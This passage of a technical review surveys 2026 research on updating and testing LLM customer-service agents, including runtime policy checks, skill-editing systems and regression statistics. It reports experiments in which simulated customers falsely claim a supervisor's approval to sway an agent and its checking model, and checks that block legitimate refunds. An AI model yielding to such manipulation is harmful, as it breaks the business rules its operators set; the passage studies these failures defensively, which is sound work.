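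3. It runs the trigger on a sample of other cases. If the trigger catches cases it shouldn't, the model adds conditions, such as a supplier or a range of amounts.

The loop runs up to three times. If the trigger still catches unintended cases, the expert sees a warning. No rule goes live without the expert's approval, and the software backs up the existing rules before adding a new one.

Because the loop is program code, the model can't skip it. The loop tests when a rule fires, but none of its three checks runs the correction and compares the result with a correct answer. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the loop guarantees correct rules.

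The loop also works better for isolated errors than for policy changes. An invoice correction for one supplier should not affect other suppliers, whereas a shorter return window is supposed to affect thousands of orders. If the expert starts from a single March order that the agent refunded on day 20, the loop could count other late refunds as unintended matches and narrow the rule to one product line. The expert would have to notice that the rule was too narrow.

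There is no evidence yet that the approach makes an agent more accurate. The researchers provide a working open-source implementation and test its software components, but they do not compare error rates before and after correction.

Timing is also harder for refunds. An invoice decision can wait in a folder while another program corrects it, but a refund agent may have already called the payment tool and told the customer the result before any correction arrives. The retailer would have to hold both the payment and the reply until the correction layer had finished.

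### Checking an action before it runs

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a second model between a customer-service agent and its tools. The second model checks any proposed call that would change a record, such as cancelling a booking, but lets lookups through unchecked. For each call it checks, it reads the conversation, the full policy and a checklist for that tool, then marks each checklist item as met or not met. It then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation of the booking.

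A model reads the policy and the list of tools in advance and writes a checklist for each tool that changes something. Another model call then reviews the checklists against the policy. A company could repeat this process after each rule change. Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand. Of 43 requirements, the checklists contained 34 exactly and eight in part. They omitted one, which forbids changing cabins after the passenger has flown part of the trip. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy in some respect, and the checklists allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four.

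The model reviewer had let all of these errors through. It could miss a miscopied return window in the same way. The checking model also reads the original policy, which limits the harm, but it may not follow the policy when the miscopied version conflicts with it.

The researchers tested the check on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which Cao found ambiguous airline rules. They compared it with ToolGuard, whose coded checks use only the details of the proposed call. The table gives the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed correctly on all four attempts.

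| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

For GPT 5.4 and Gemini, the whole gain came from the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three agents got all 24 right on every attempt. Claude completed two more of the 26 tasks that require an action than it had before. The gains were much smaller outside the airline. GPT 5.4 completed 69 of 114 tasks in the shop, up from 68, and 23 of 114 at a telephone company, up from 22.

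ToolGuard reduced the scores of two agents because it blocked legitimate actions. The researchers found that 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup, neither of which is available to a check that receives only the call. When they hid the conversation from a version of their own checking model, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that require an action. A return window is better suited to a code check because it depends only on two dates.

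The conversation can also influence a model that reads it. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT 5.4 handled 21 refusal tasks correctly on all four attempts, down from 24. Like LedgerAgent's check, PolicyGuard does not stop the agent from promising a refund.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) applies rules at five points in IBM's CUGA agent. An intent guard can reject a request before the agent sees it. A playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt when a request matches its trigger, and a tool guide adds notes to a tool's description. A tool approval requires a person's consent before the agent uses a risky tool. An output formatter shapes the final answer. A drafter can therefore write the same business rule as an instruction, which the model may ignore, or as a check that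 it can't bypass.

Success rates rose by 15 to 38 percentage points across three models and two sets of office tasks. In a closer study of 26 back-office tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 46% of the time with no policies, 72% with two and 78% with five. The paper's appendix classifies four of the five policies as playbooks and the other as a tool guide. All five give the model more text to read, so this study doesn't measure the effect of checks that block an action.

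The five policies also address specific failures on the same 26 tasks. One tells the agent to divide a total by the number of job openings when a user asks for an average, which fixed the one task that needed it. Shlomov and colleagues report no results on new tasks. The extra instructions also raised GPT-4.1's token use on the back-office benchmark from 2.7 million to 8.8 million, and token use determines much of the cost of running the model.

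### The refund change in each form

The retailer's new rule is short enough to draft in every form. The wording below assumes, as before, that the window runs from the day of the order.

| Form | Draft | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | "Customers may return orders placed before 1 March within 30 days of the order date, and later orders within 14 days." | The agent reads both windows and applies the wrong one |
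| Skill | "Look up the order date; do not rely on the customer's memory. Before 1 March, the window is 30 days. From 1 March, it is 14. Tell the customer the last day for a return." | The agent doesn't load the skill, or an old line in the prompt contradicts it |
| Correction rule | If the decision is "refund", the order date is 1 March or later and the order is more than 14 days old, change the decision to "refuse" | The trigger is too narrow, or the correction arrives after the payment |
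| Coded check | Allow a refund if the order is at most 14 days old, or if it predates 1 March and is at most 30 days old | The code receives a wrong date, or blocks an exception that nobody coded |
| Model check | "Has a lookup confirmed the order date? Is the order within the window for that date?" | The checklist contains a wrong number, or the customer talks the checking model round |

The two checks protect the retailer's money better than they protect its customers. When the agent wrongly refuses the February customer, it proposes no payment, so the checks have nothing to examine. A correction rule could catch the refusal if the agent records its decision, but that requires a second rule with the opposite effect. Even with these checks, the prompt or the skill still has to be correct.

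A returns manager can read the prompt and the skill without help, and the checklist nearly as easily. She could probably follow the correction rule too, but she couldn't tell from it how the agent behaves overall, because that depends on the original instructions plus every correction added since. If the prompt still has 30 days and a correction changes the answer to 14, anyone who reads only the prompt will be misled. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues recommend moving frequent corrections into the agent itself and retiring the rule, but their software does not yet do this.

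Running costs differ more than drafting costs. The prompt text adds a sentence to all 20,000 daily conversations, while the agent loads the skill only for returns. The coded check took a fraction of a millisecond in the earlier measurements, and a correction rule that sets a fixed value should be similarly fast. A model check needs at least one more model call for every proposed refund, or 4,000 extra calls a day if a fifth of conversations reach that point. Model checks also lengthen conversations. On airline tasks that required an action, PolicyGuard added between 1.7 and 3.8 messages on average, because the agent had to fix what was missing. Kang and colleagues tried a smaller checking model with GPT 5.4, which saved about 13% per attempt but lost half of the 12-point gain.

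A prompt search would be unnecessary for an announced change like this one, because the retailer already knows the rule and GEPA would run hundreds or thousands of simulated conversations to rediscover it from scores. Search and error grouping make more sense when the agent keeps failing and nobody knows why. In either case, someone still has to find the other copies of the rule, because none of these systems would do that.

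A sensible draft for 1 March would put both windows in the skill, remove the old number from the prompt and add the coded check to the refund tool. A model check would add little because the rule depends on dates. It might help more in deciding whether a jacket is "unused", which code can't judge, though the small gain in the simulated shop is weak support for using one.

The draft should also set 31 March as the date for removing the 30-day exception, because by then it will serve no purpose and the agent could still misread it. Agent Gym lets staff switch off a correction rule but has no expiry dates, so someone at the retailer would have to remember to switch it off.

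## How is a proposed update tested before it can be approved?

Before anyone approves the draft for 1 March, the retailer needs evidence that the agent applies both return windows correctly and that the draft causes no regressions. A regression is a case that the current agent handles correctly and the updated one gets wrong. One successful conversation is weak evidence because an agent can answer the same request differently on two attempts.

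### Testing the parts before the whole agent

In most tests of agents, someone talks to the agent as a user would and judges the result. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and AWS, points out that such tests are slow and do not show which part of the agent caused a failure. It adopts a testing order from conventional software, in which a team tests single components, then how they work together, then the whole agent, and stops at the first level that fails.

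For the refund agent, a component test could give the refund tool's new date check an order from 1 March and a refund request from 16 March, then confirm that the check blocks the payment. Such tests don't call a model, so they cost almost nothing to run. The help-centre article also needs a component test, to confirm that a search returns the new text and not the old.

Kohl and colleagues test how components work together by using traces, which are logs of every model call and tool call with its inputs and results. In one test, a driver gives a BMW support agent a new phone number, and a program checks the trace to see whether the agent called the update tool with that number. Because the program checks only the agent's actions, the same test works in German or Chinese. The retailer could use the same kind of test to check that its agent looks up the order date before proposing a refund.

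Some situations are hard to reach on purpose because the model's replies vary, so Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a mock that returns scripted replies. In another test, the mock carries the conversation to the point where the driver asks for winter tyres. The real model then takes over, and the program checks that it books an appointment. A mock can't show whether the real model follows a reworded skill, so any test of the retailer's new wording has to run the real model.

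Kohl and colleagues say these methods helped their developers find causes faster and reuse tests, but they did not measure the benefit against a team working without the methods.

### Simulated customers and graders

Testing the whole agent usually requires a customer for it to talk to, and a model can play the customer, as in tau-bench. Simulated customers can leave out an order number, dispute a refusal or claim that a supervisor has approved the refund, as they did in the PolicyGuard experiments. Borkakoty and colleagues found that outcomes also varied with the customer's personality, which is a reason to run each refund case with customers of several personalities.

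The test then needs a grader. A program that compares the shop's database with an answer key will catch a refund that should not exist. It will miss a refund that the agent promised but a coded check blocked, which a person or a model can catch by grading the conversation. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) draws on earlier studies to put the rough cost of grading a thousand answers at a cent for exact matching, $10–50 for a model and more than $1,000 for people. Model graders also make mistakes, which affects how many tests a team needs.

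If there is no agreed answer, a team can still test consistency by sending the agent the same request in two wordings and checking that it makes the same decision both times. For the retailer, this would show whether how the agent interprets "unused" depends on the customer's description of the jacket, but not which decision is right.

### Turning a past failure into a test

An agent's failures are hard to reproduce because the model may take a different path on the next run and the order records may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer can later replay the run, taking some steps from the recording and running others live with new code.

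In one example, a refund tool paid out a sum based on the order number, and the repair added a cap. The test sends the model's original recorded request to the repaired tool and checks that the tool rejects it. If the test also reused the tool's recorded output, the new code would never run and the result would be the same with or without the repair.

To check what such tests catch, Chawla and Koul put 192 small faults into the repaired tools, one at a time. Their tests detected 51, while a full replay from the recording detected none. Of the 141 faults their tests missed, 110 didn't change the tool's result on the recorded input. With the other 31, the tool still blocked the action but its result differed in details that the tests ignored. A test built from a recording therefore covers only the recorded case. If the retailer records a customer asking for a refund on a 20-day-old March order,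 the test will pass whether the limit is 14 days or 15.

The benchmark uses a simulated model and has only six incidents, all built by the researchers. It supports using replay to test tools and checks, but doesn't show how well replay tests a reworded prompt. The retailer would also have to make some new recordings, because the new returns skill adds an order lookup, and replay stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls to a recorded step than it did originally.

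### Writing cases from the changed clause

A rule that has not taken effect has no past failures to record, so its test cases have to be written from its text. ESCROW, a system for updating agents at the bank BMO Financial Group, uses a model to write them (Shu, Dan and colleagues, *ESCROW*, 2026). The model compares the policy with the agent's skills and writes a short record for every clause that no skill covers. Another model call turns each record into a task with marking criteria. The instructions for this call are to add no requirements that the source doesn't state and, if it can't establish the right answer, to skip the case and explain why.

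Skipped cases can be as useful as completed ones. The return window for the exchanged jacket depends on whether the replacement counts as a new order, so that case should be on the list of skipped cases and then go to the person responsible for returns.

For the retailer, the clause produces test cases on both sides of each limit, again assuming that the window runs from the day of the order.

| Order date | Request date | Right result | Error that the case would catch |
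|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 12 March | Refund | The agent applies 14 days to every order |
| 28 February | 30 March | Refund | Someone removed the exception too early |
| 28 February | 31 March | Refuse | Earlier orders have no limit at all |
| 1 March | 15 March | Refund | The agent miscounts the last day |
| 1 March | 16 March | Refuse | The agent treats 1 March as an earlier order, or an old "30 days" remains |
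| 5 March, though the customer says February | 25 March | Refuse | The agent trusts the customer's memory |

The retailer's existing cases all involve orders placed before 1 March, so none of them tests the 14-day window, and the incumbent would pass them all. If the testing software uses today's date, the orders will also seem older than they were when the customer requested a refund, and the answer key will be wrong. The retailer should set the test date in each old case to the date of the refund request, then make a copy with the order and request dates moved forward by the same number of days. An order from 10 January with a refund request on 30 January becomes an order from 11 March with a request on 31 March. The order is 20 days old in both versions, but the right answer changes from refund to refusal.

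Answers change only for orders that are 15 to 30 days old. The other copies must still pass, along with cases on payment methods, broken goods and everything else the clause doesn't mention.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever a team changes the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the documents. The team checks for broken constraints rather than identical text. Freezing the set works well for these changes because the right answers stay the same. A new business policy changes some of the right answers, so the retailer has to correct the set before using it.

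### General improvements that make an agent worse

An edit unrelated to a business rule can also cause harm. Commey tested additions that many people would expect to improve any prompt, using two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a desktop computer. Each model had 30 cases in each of three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions on matters such as length.

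Commey compared a basic prompt with four expanded versions. One added a short wrapper about following instructions, and another appended generic rules to the user's message. A third used a full "improved" system prompt. The last added general guidance that told the model to respect each task's format and sources. The table shows how many cases Qwen passed.

| Prompt | Extraction (30) | Answers from documents (30) | Instructions (30) | Total (90) |
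|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Short wrapper | 4 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| Generic rules | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Full improved prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| Guidance written to avoid conflicts | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

The generic rules cut Qwen's passes on document questions from 26 to 9. Its total fell by only two because it passed 18 more extraction cases, which nearly offset the losses in the other two tasks. With the full prompt, its total rose by 15 even though it passed 10 fewer document questions.

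With Llama, by contrast, the generic rules raised the score on document questions from 19 to 22, while the full prompt and the conflict-free guidance each lowered it to 16. Changes of three cases could be chance, but Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance. A prompt addition that helps one model may therefore hurt another, so a retailer that changes its model should retest its old prompt improvements.

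Commey wrote the prompts, cases and checks, and ran each case once. The large gains in extraction partly reflect a weak basic prompt, which often led the models to wrap the data in extra formatting. The document score counts citation marks and expected terms, so a lower score doesn't prove the answers were false. Larger and newer models may also react less strongly. The results still show how an edit can improve the total score while making the models worse at one kind of task.

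### Scoring each kind of case separately

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging regressions on groups of related cases, because one failed case is weak evidence about an agent whose answers vary, and the overall score doesn't show which behaviour has changed. The method groups similar cases on which the agent performs consistently, then runs a few from each group to predict where a change has done harm. It found the harmed groups more reliably than random selection did, but it was tested on software repair, and its measurements would need redesigning for refunds.

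Small tests of other systems show the same unevenness. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Claude on programming tasks and found that database and login functions remained stable, while tasks with structured data changed more. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) removed key safety rules from a prompt for handling tickets. The share of tickets that passed the policy checks fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, while the share handled successfully fell by only 27 and 33. An automatic release gate, which blocks a candidate whose scores fall too far, stopped both versions.

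The gate stopped a prompt with its safety rules deleted, which is an easy fault to catch, and also a subtler faulty prompt that lowered one policy score by two points. With 60 tickets in each dataset, two points is about one ticket, so a gate this sensitive might also block harmless edits.

For the refund agent, orders from before 1 March should be a separate group. In the earlier example, they account for one conversation in a hundred. If the test cases follow the same proportions, an agent that refuses all of these customers loses only one point from its total score.

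### How ESCROW drafts and tests an update

ESCROW applies a minimum score to each group. BMO uses ESCROW to maintain an agent that audits the pay slips, tax forms and financial statements that people submit with mortgage applications. The agent follows 78 policy documents covering 23 types of paperwork.

A model divides each policy document into complete procedures, such as the full audit of a pay slip, and rewrites each procedure as a skill that links to the relevant clauses. This produced more than 100 skills. The test cases come from policy clauses, staff corrections and records of the agent's work. Each case includes a task, the right answer and a description of the fault. The agent being tested never sees the description.

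An update then goes through these steps:

1. ESCROW finds the skills whose descriptions match the current cases and scores them to set a baseline.
2. It picks a version to build on from a shortlist of up to three, taking each in turn.
3. It divides the cases into batches. A separate model session, called a diagnoser, examines each batch and proposes edits to particular skills.
4. It drops edits to any skill that fewer than 40% of the diagnosers wanted to change. Another model call merges the remaining proposals into one plan.
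5. A model rewrites the chosen skills. Its prompt includes some previously fixed cases that depend on them, as behaviour to preserve.
6. The agent runs the new version on the current cases and on a sample from the regression pool, the store of cases that earlier updates fixed. The sample is half the size of the current set.
7. If the new version passes the minimum in every category, ESCROW compares its accuracy and cost with those of the versions on the shortlist.

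The process ends when no new version has made the shortlist for three rounds in a row.

An edit to the pay-slip skill is an example of what the diagnosers look for. The original skill calculated base pay as the hourly rate times the hours worked. Reviewers complained that the agent reported this result as if it appeared on the document. The revised skill has the agent copy the printed figure and use the calculation only as a cross-check.

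The minimum in step 7 is a floor for each category c:

PR_c(P′) ≥ (1 − ε) × PR_c(P₀)

P₀ is the set of skills at the start of the update, P′ is the new version, and PR_c is the share of cases in category c that the agent passes. The tolerance ε is 5%. If the original skills passed 60 of 70 cases in a category, the new version has to pass at least 57 of the 70, no matter how much it improves in other categories.

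ESCROW keeps the floor tied to P₀ throughout an update. If it instead compared each version with its immediate parent, ten successive losses of 5% could lower a category's score to 60% of its original value. But the next update starts from the new skills and sets a new floor, so four updates could still lower the score to 81% of its original value unless someone also compares the result with a fixed earlier version.

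A more accurate version can cost more to run, so ESCROW shortlists every version unless another is at least as accurate and costs no more. Staff could choose an expensive version for large loans and a cheaper one for routine screening. In the experiments, Shu and colleagues always chose the most accurate version on the shortlist.

### ESCROW's results on mortgage documents

The researchers gave ESCROW 210 cases to learn from and held out another 210 for testing. Each set had 70 cases from each of three categories. "General" covers routine work and small errors, "hallucination" covers answers with no basis in the documents, and "special" covers situations that the policy doesn't address explicitly. The table shows scores on the held-out cases.

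| Method | General | Hallucination | Special | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the prompt, no skills | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.210 |
| Skills written by a model | 0.657 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.233 |
| The same skills edited by experts | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| One update from all the feedback at once | 0.743 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.657 |
| AutoSkill, an earlier method | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.543 | 0.710 |
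| ESCROW | 0.857 | 0.914 | 0.629 | 0.800 |

ESCROW's lead over AutoSkill is unlikely to be due to chance. The two methods differed on 37 cases, and ESCROW won 28 of them. ESCROW used about as much input per case as AutoSkill and produced 37% less output.

The comparison with experts is less fair because ESCROW tested every version, while the experts, according to Shu and colleagues, relied on intuition and did not repeatedly rescore their edits. The result therefore supports testing edits, but does not show whether experts with the same tests would have done worse than the model.

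These scores are pass@3, which counts a case as passed if the agent gets it right at least once in three attempts. ESCROW's 0.800 means the agent did so on 168 of the 210 cases. If attempts were independent, an agent that was right only 42% of the time would get the same score. A bank that audits each document once needs to know how often a single attempt succeeds.

ESCROW's lead is 14.4 points on a single attempt and 9.0 when one success in three attempts is enough, so the choice of measure doesn't explain it. But the three-attempt measure weakens the floor, because a new version that gets a case right once in three attempts scores the same as an old version that was right every time. An agent can therefore become much less reliable without failing the test. For refunds, the retailer should count a case as passed only if every attempt succeeds, as PolicyBank's stricter measure does.

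The scores that Shu and colleagues describe as production results come from test runs, although the policies, skills and cases came from the live system. The paper reports no error rate from live audits. The test categories are equal in size, unlike the normal mix of cases, so 0.800 does not estimate everyday accuracy. The researchers work for BMO, which has not released the data or code.

ESCROW also did well on tau-bench, tying with the single batch update at 0.98 on 40 held-out shop tasks. On 25 airline tasks, it scored 0.96 and AutoSkill scored 0.92, a difference of one task. Shu and colleagues left the airline tasks unchanged, including those that Princeton lists as faulty. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning wrong answers from the key, which a gate that uses the same key can't detect.

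### Did the floor make a difference?

In one run, the floor rejected four of nine candidates because their accuracy had fallen too far in one category. Each had higher total accuracy and lower cost than a version on the shortlist. Total accuracy can therefore hide losses in a category, though the losses here may have been small. The run used only 40 learning cases, or about 13 per category, so a net loss of one case was enough for rejection.

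The floor may also have protected only one category. The original skills scored 0.043 on hallucination and zero on special cases in the held-out set. If they scored as low on the learning cases, the floor for those two categories was close to zero, and almost any new version would have met it.

When the researchers turned the floor off, the final score fell from 0.762 to 0.743 (four cases out of 210). The error ranges, 0.70 to 0.82 and 0.66 to 0.78, overlap by about two thirds. Without the floor, the final version lost two cases in each of two categories and none in the third, so no category's score dropped sharply. Allowing no losses at all gave 0.748, also slightly below the default's 0.762.

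The experiment doesn't support crediting the floor with much of ESCROW's accuracy, but the floor may still be useful. Even without it, ESCROW tested every version and selected for accuracy, which probably prevented most of the damage. The floor protects against a rare, lopsided loss, and one run without such a loss is weak evidence about its value.

Other settings changed the score more. Building only on the current best version lowered it to 0.714. The score did not rise or fall steadily with the number of cases given to each diagnoser. Batches of 4 and 20 scored 0.595 and 0.552, batches of 1 and 40 both scored 0.724, and the default size, which appears to lie between 4 and 20, scored 0.762. Since each setting had one run, chance in the drafting process may explain part of this pattern and could easily explain a difference of 0.019.

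### What the regression pool protects

A later update can undo an earlier repair. To test this, Shu and colleagues ran one update for each of four successive 15-day periods of staff feedback, using 210 cases from each period, both with and without the regression pool. The table shows the share of cases passed after each update.

| Cases tested | Pool | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
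| All learning cases so far | With | 0.848 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| All learning cases so far | Without | 0.857 | 0.814 | 0.767 | 0.700 |
| Fixed held-out set | With | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Fixed held-out set | Without | 0.786 | 0.795 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

By the fourth update, the version with the pool passed about 116 more of the 840 accumulated cases than the version without it, a difference well outside the range of chance. The pool did not noticeably reduce the agent's ability to learn from each new period.

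Without the pool, the agent's score on unseen cases rose slightly while its score on old ones fell, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was forgetting how to do its job. The pool's advantage on unseen cases was only 0.033, and the error range included zero. One explanation is that the pool mainly preserves repairs to particular past cases, partly because ESCROW keeps using those cases to write and select new versions. Preserving those repairs is still valuable to a company, since a customer who has complained about an error will not want to see it again, but it is weaker evidence that the agent will do better with new customers.

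The four updates were also replayed offline on feedback that had already been collected, so the updated agents did not make the errors they learned from next. In live use, an update that introduced a new kind of mistake would change the feedback collected in the next period.

As the pool grows, ESCROW tests only a sample, giving priority to cases that depend on the edited skills. If a bad edit breaks a fraction α of those cases, a sample of n includes at least one broken case with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 10% and 20 sampled cases, the probability is 88%, regardless of pool size. But finding a broken case is not enough to reject the edit, because the 5% tolerance allows four net losses in a category where the original skills passed 80 cases.

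Testing is also the main expense. Testing a candidate three times on each of 210 current cases and 105 from the pool takes 945 runs. One candidate in the experiments cost $1.20 per case, so the full test would cost about $1,100. Shu and colleagues say this cost currently limits the system to a few hundred cases.

Each case in the pool records behaviour that was correct under the policy at the time, so a case can become wrong when a business rule changes. Shu and colleagues describe no step for correcting cases later. If the retailer stored a case without its dates, "refund this 20-day-old order" would count against an update that correctly applies the new rule. Someone has to revise such cases before testing, or the pool will help preserve the old policy.

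### GRASP and a stricter limit on losses

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer resources to test each proposed skill edit. Its agents look up results and enter orders in simulated hospital records. After each batch of tasks, a model sorts the failures by cause and proposes up to four edits, each of which adds, changes or removes a skill. *GRASP* then tests each edit on 36 earlier cases, half of which the agent had passed and half of which it had failed.

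GRASP first reruns the current skills on the probe, since some results will change by chance. It counts the old failures that now pass, F₀, and the old passes that now fail, R₀. It then counts the same things for the edited version, F(c) and R(c), and accepts the edit only if both conditions hold:

(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀

GRASP permits no increase in the number of old passes lost. If the current skills recover three old failures and lose one old pass, an edit that recovers seven and loses one is acceptable, but an edit that recovers twelve and loses two is not, even though its net gain is larger. ESCROW would tolerate a small loss in a large category. Because GRASP compares only the number of losses, it can still accept an edit that restores one old pass and breaks another.

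GRASP raised the open model gpt-oss-120b's score on the MedAgentBench benchmark from 40.6% to 88.8%, while the best of five other methods reached 67.8%. The researchers then removed parts of GRASP to see which ones mattered.

| Version of GRASP | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 88.8% |
| No limit on lost cases | 81.8% |
| Can add skills but not change or remove them | 80.2% |
| Runs the tests but picks edits at random | 67.2% |
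| Accepts all edits, up to four per batch | 63.5% |
| Accepts every edit, one per batch | 40.1% |

Accepting a series of untested edits left the agent no better than it was without skills. The limit on losses added 7 points, more than ESCROW's floor added but far less than testing did as a whole. Both experiments suggest that a company gains most from rejecting edits that don't improve the test results, with the limit on losses as a further safeguard.

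The ability to remove instructions also matters. When Moll and colleagues added the same gate to the five other methods, all five improved on familiar kinds of task, by 1.6 to 15 points, but none improved on unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute GRASP's advantage to its small library, from which it can delete skills. The retailer has a similar reason to remove "30 days" from the prompt instead of adding a correction below it.

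Test results are also specific to the model tested. GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% with skills it had written and tested itself, 72.4% with skills written and tested by gpt-oss-120b, and 45.1% without skills. If the retailer replaces its model, it can no longer use the old test results to predict how well the agent will perform.

GRASP gained only 0.9 points on open-ended computer tasks. On a second hospital benchmark, it did not clearly help GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 20.4% to 30.9% on familiar tasks, but fell from 83.6% to 67.0% on kinds of task absent from its training and probe cases, with large differences between runs. A gate can protect only the behaviour its cases test. If the retailer's tests include no gift-card orders, a new returns skill could break gift-card refunds and still pass.

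## How many tests does it take to trust an update?

Suppose the retailer tests both versions of its refund agent, and the incumbent gets 90% of the cases right while the candidate gets 87%. If the difference is real and the test cases resemble live traffic, the candidate would mishandle 600 more of the 20,000 daily conversations. But the candidate might have beaten the incumbent on a different set of cases. How much the retailer can trust the result depends largely on how many cases it ran.

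### Detecting a fall of three points

A test can raise a false alarm about a candidate that is as good as the incumbent, or it can miss a real fall. The chance of catching a real fall of a given size is the test's power. Teams often accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases each version needs:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / (p_b − p_c)²

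Here p_b and p_c are the true pass rates of the incumbent and the candidate. The two z values, from the normal distribution, are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm risk and 0.842 for 80% power. For pass rates of 90% and 87%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,400 cases per version.

| Fall in the pass rate | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 155 |
| 90% to 85% | 540 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,400 |
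| 90% to 89% | 11,600 |

Many published tests of agents are much smaller. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that if an update fixed 5% of tasks and broke none, the paper's 60-task benchmarks would show a statistically significant gain only 7.9% of the time. Detecting that gain 80% of the time would take 157 tasks.

A small test should therefore often be inconclusive. Bhardwaj's method allows three results: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the agent has to be right at least 85% of the time. If it gets 45 of 50 cases right, its true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive at 90 of 100. At 180 of 200, the bottom of the range rises just above 85%, so the agent passes.

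### Running both versions on the same cases

The table assumes that each version gets its own set of cases. If both versions run on the same cases, a hard case counts against both, and only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. Let b be the share of cases that the candidate breaks and f the share that it fixes. The number of shared cases is then:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [b + f − (b − f)²] / (b − f)²

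In every row below, the pass rate falls from 90% to 87%.

| Candidate breaks | Candidate fixes | Shared cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 340 |
| 5% | 2% | 475 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,160 |
| 11.7% | 8.7% | 1,400 |

In the last row, the two versions' errors are unrelated, so sharing cases saves nothing. In the second row, running both versions on 475 shared cases takes 950 conversations, compared with 2,800 for separate sets.

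*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the saving on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired formula typically required 2.15 times fewer cases, with a range of 1.6 to 2.75 for the middle half of the pairs. Two versions of one agent probably agree more often than two different models do, although random variation between runs also causes disagreements.

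Kotawala also warns about a common error in calculating this number. A team needs 1,028 shared cases to compare models at 65% and 60% whose results have a correlation of 0.30. With three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala checked, a user would get 515 by treating the output as the number for separate samples and applying the usual correction for pairing.

The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Fifty variations on one February refund may all fail for the same reason, so the retailer learns much less from them than from requests by 50 different customers. Kotawala took the top ten models on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and compared each model with the one ranked just below it. Four of the nine pairs were too close to separate reliably, and the number rose to six once Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject.

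### One success in three runs, or three in three

Running each test case several times shows how consistent the agent is, but the result depends heavily on what the team counts as a pass. If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.2³) but only a 51% chance of succeeding all three times (0.8³).

| Success on one run | At least once in three | All three times |
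|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 22% |
| 80% | 99% | 51% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97% |

ESCROW counted a task as passed if at least one of three runs succeeded. By that measure, an agent that fails one run in five scores less than a percentage point below an agent that fails one in twenty. If all three runs must succeed, the gap is about 35 points. A company that handles each refund once will get the single-run success rate, while the all-three rate measures how many kinds of request the agent handles reliably.

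Real runs are not fully independent, because some cases are harder than others. At the extreme, an agent could always pass 80% of the cases and always fail the rest, and then both measures would be 80%. A large gap between the measures therefore means the agent is inconsistent on many cases, while a small gap means particular cases fail every time, and someone should check whether the written rule covers them.

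Repeated runs do not replace additional cases. If the agent answers each case the same way every time, three runs on 100 cases give the retailer no more information than one run.

### The best of twenty candidates

Drafting models can easily produce many candidates, which raises the risk of mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose a model writes 20 candidates that are each correct 90% of the time, and the retailer tests each on its own sample of 100 cases. The best score will be about 95% on average, just by luck. The retailer would release that candidate expecting a five-point improvement and get none. If all 20 are tested on the same cases, their scores tend to move together, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

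*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated a similar contest between two equally good systems. Reporting a system's best score overstated its quality by 1.5 points when it had three variants and by 4.0 points when it had 50. Adding test cases reduces this bias only slowly. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a leaderboard with half as many tasks has about 1.4 times the bias.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in systems that improve their own prompts. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four versions of its prompt, scored them on a selection set, and kept the best if it beat the current version. The researchers also scored the results on 600 items not used for selection. When the selection set had only 16 items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on those 600 items. A selection set of 256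 items reduced the excess to between 1 and 5 points.

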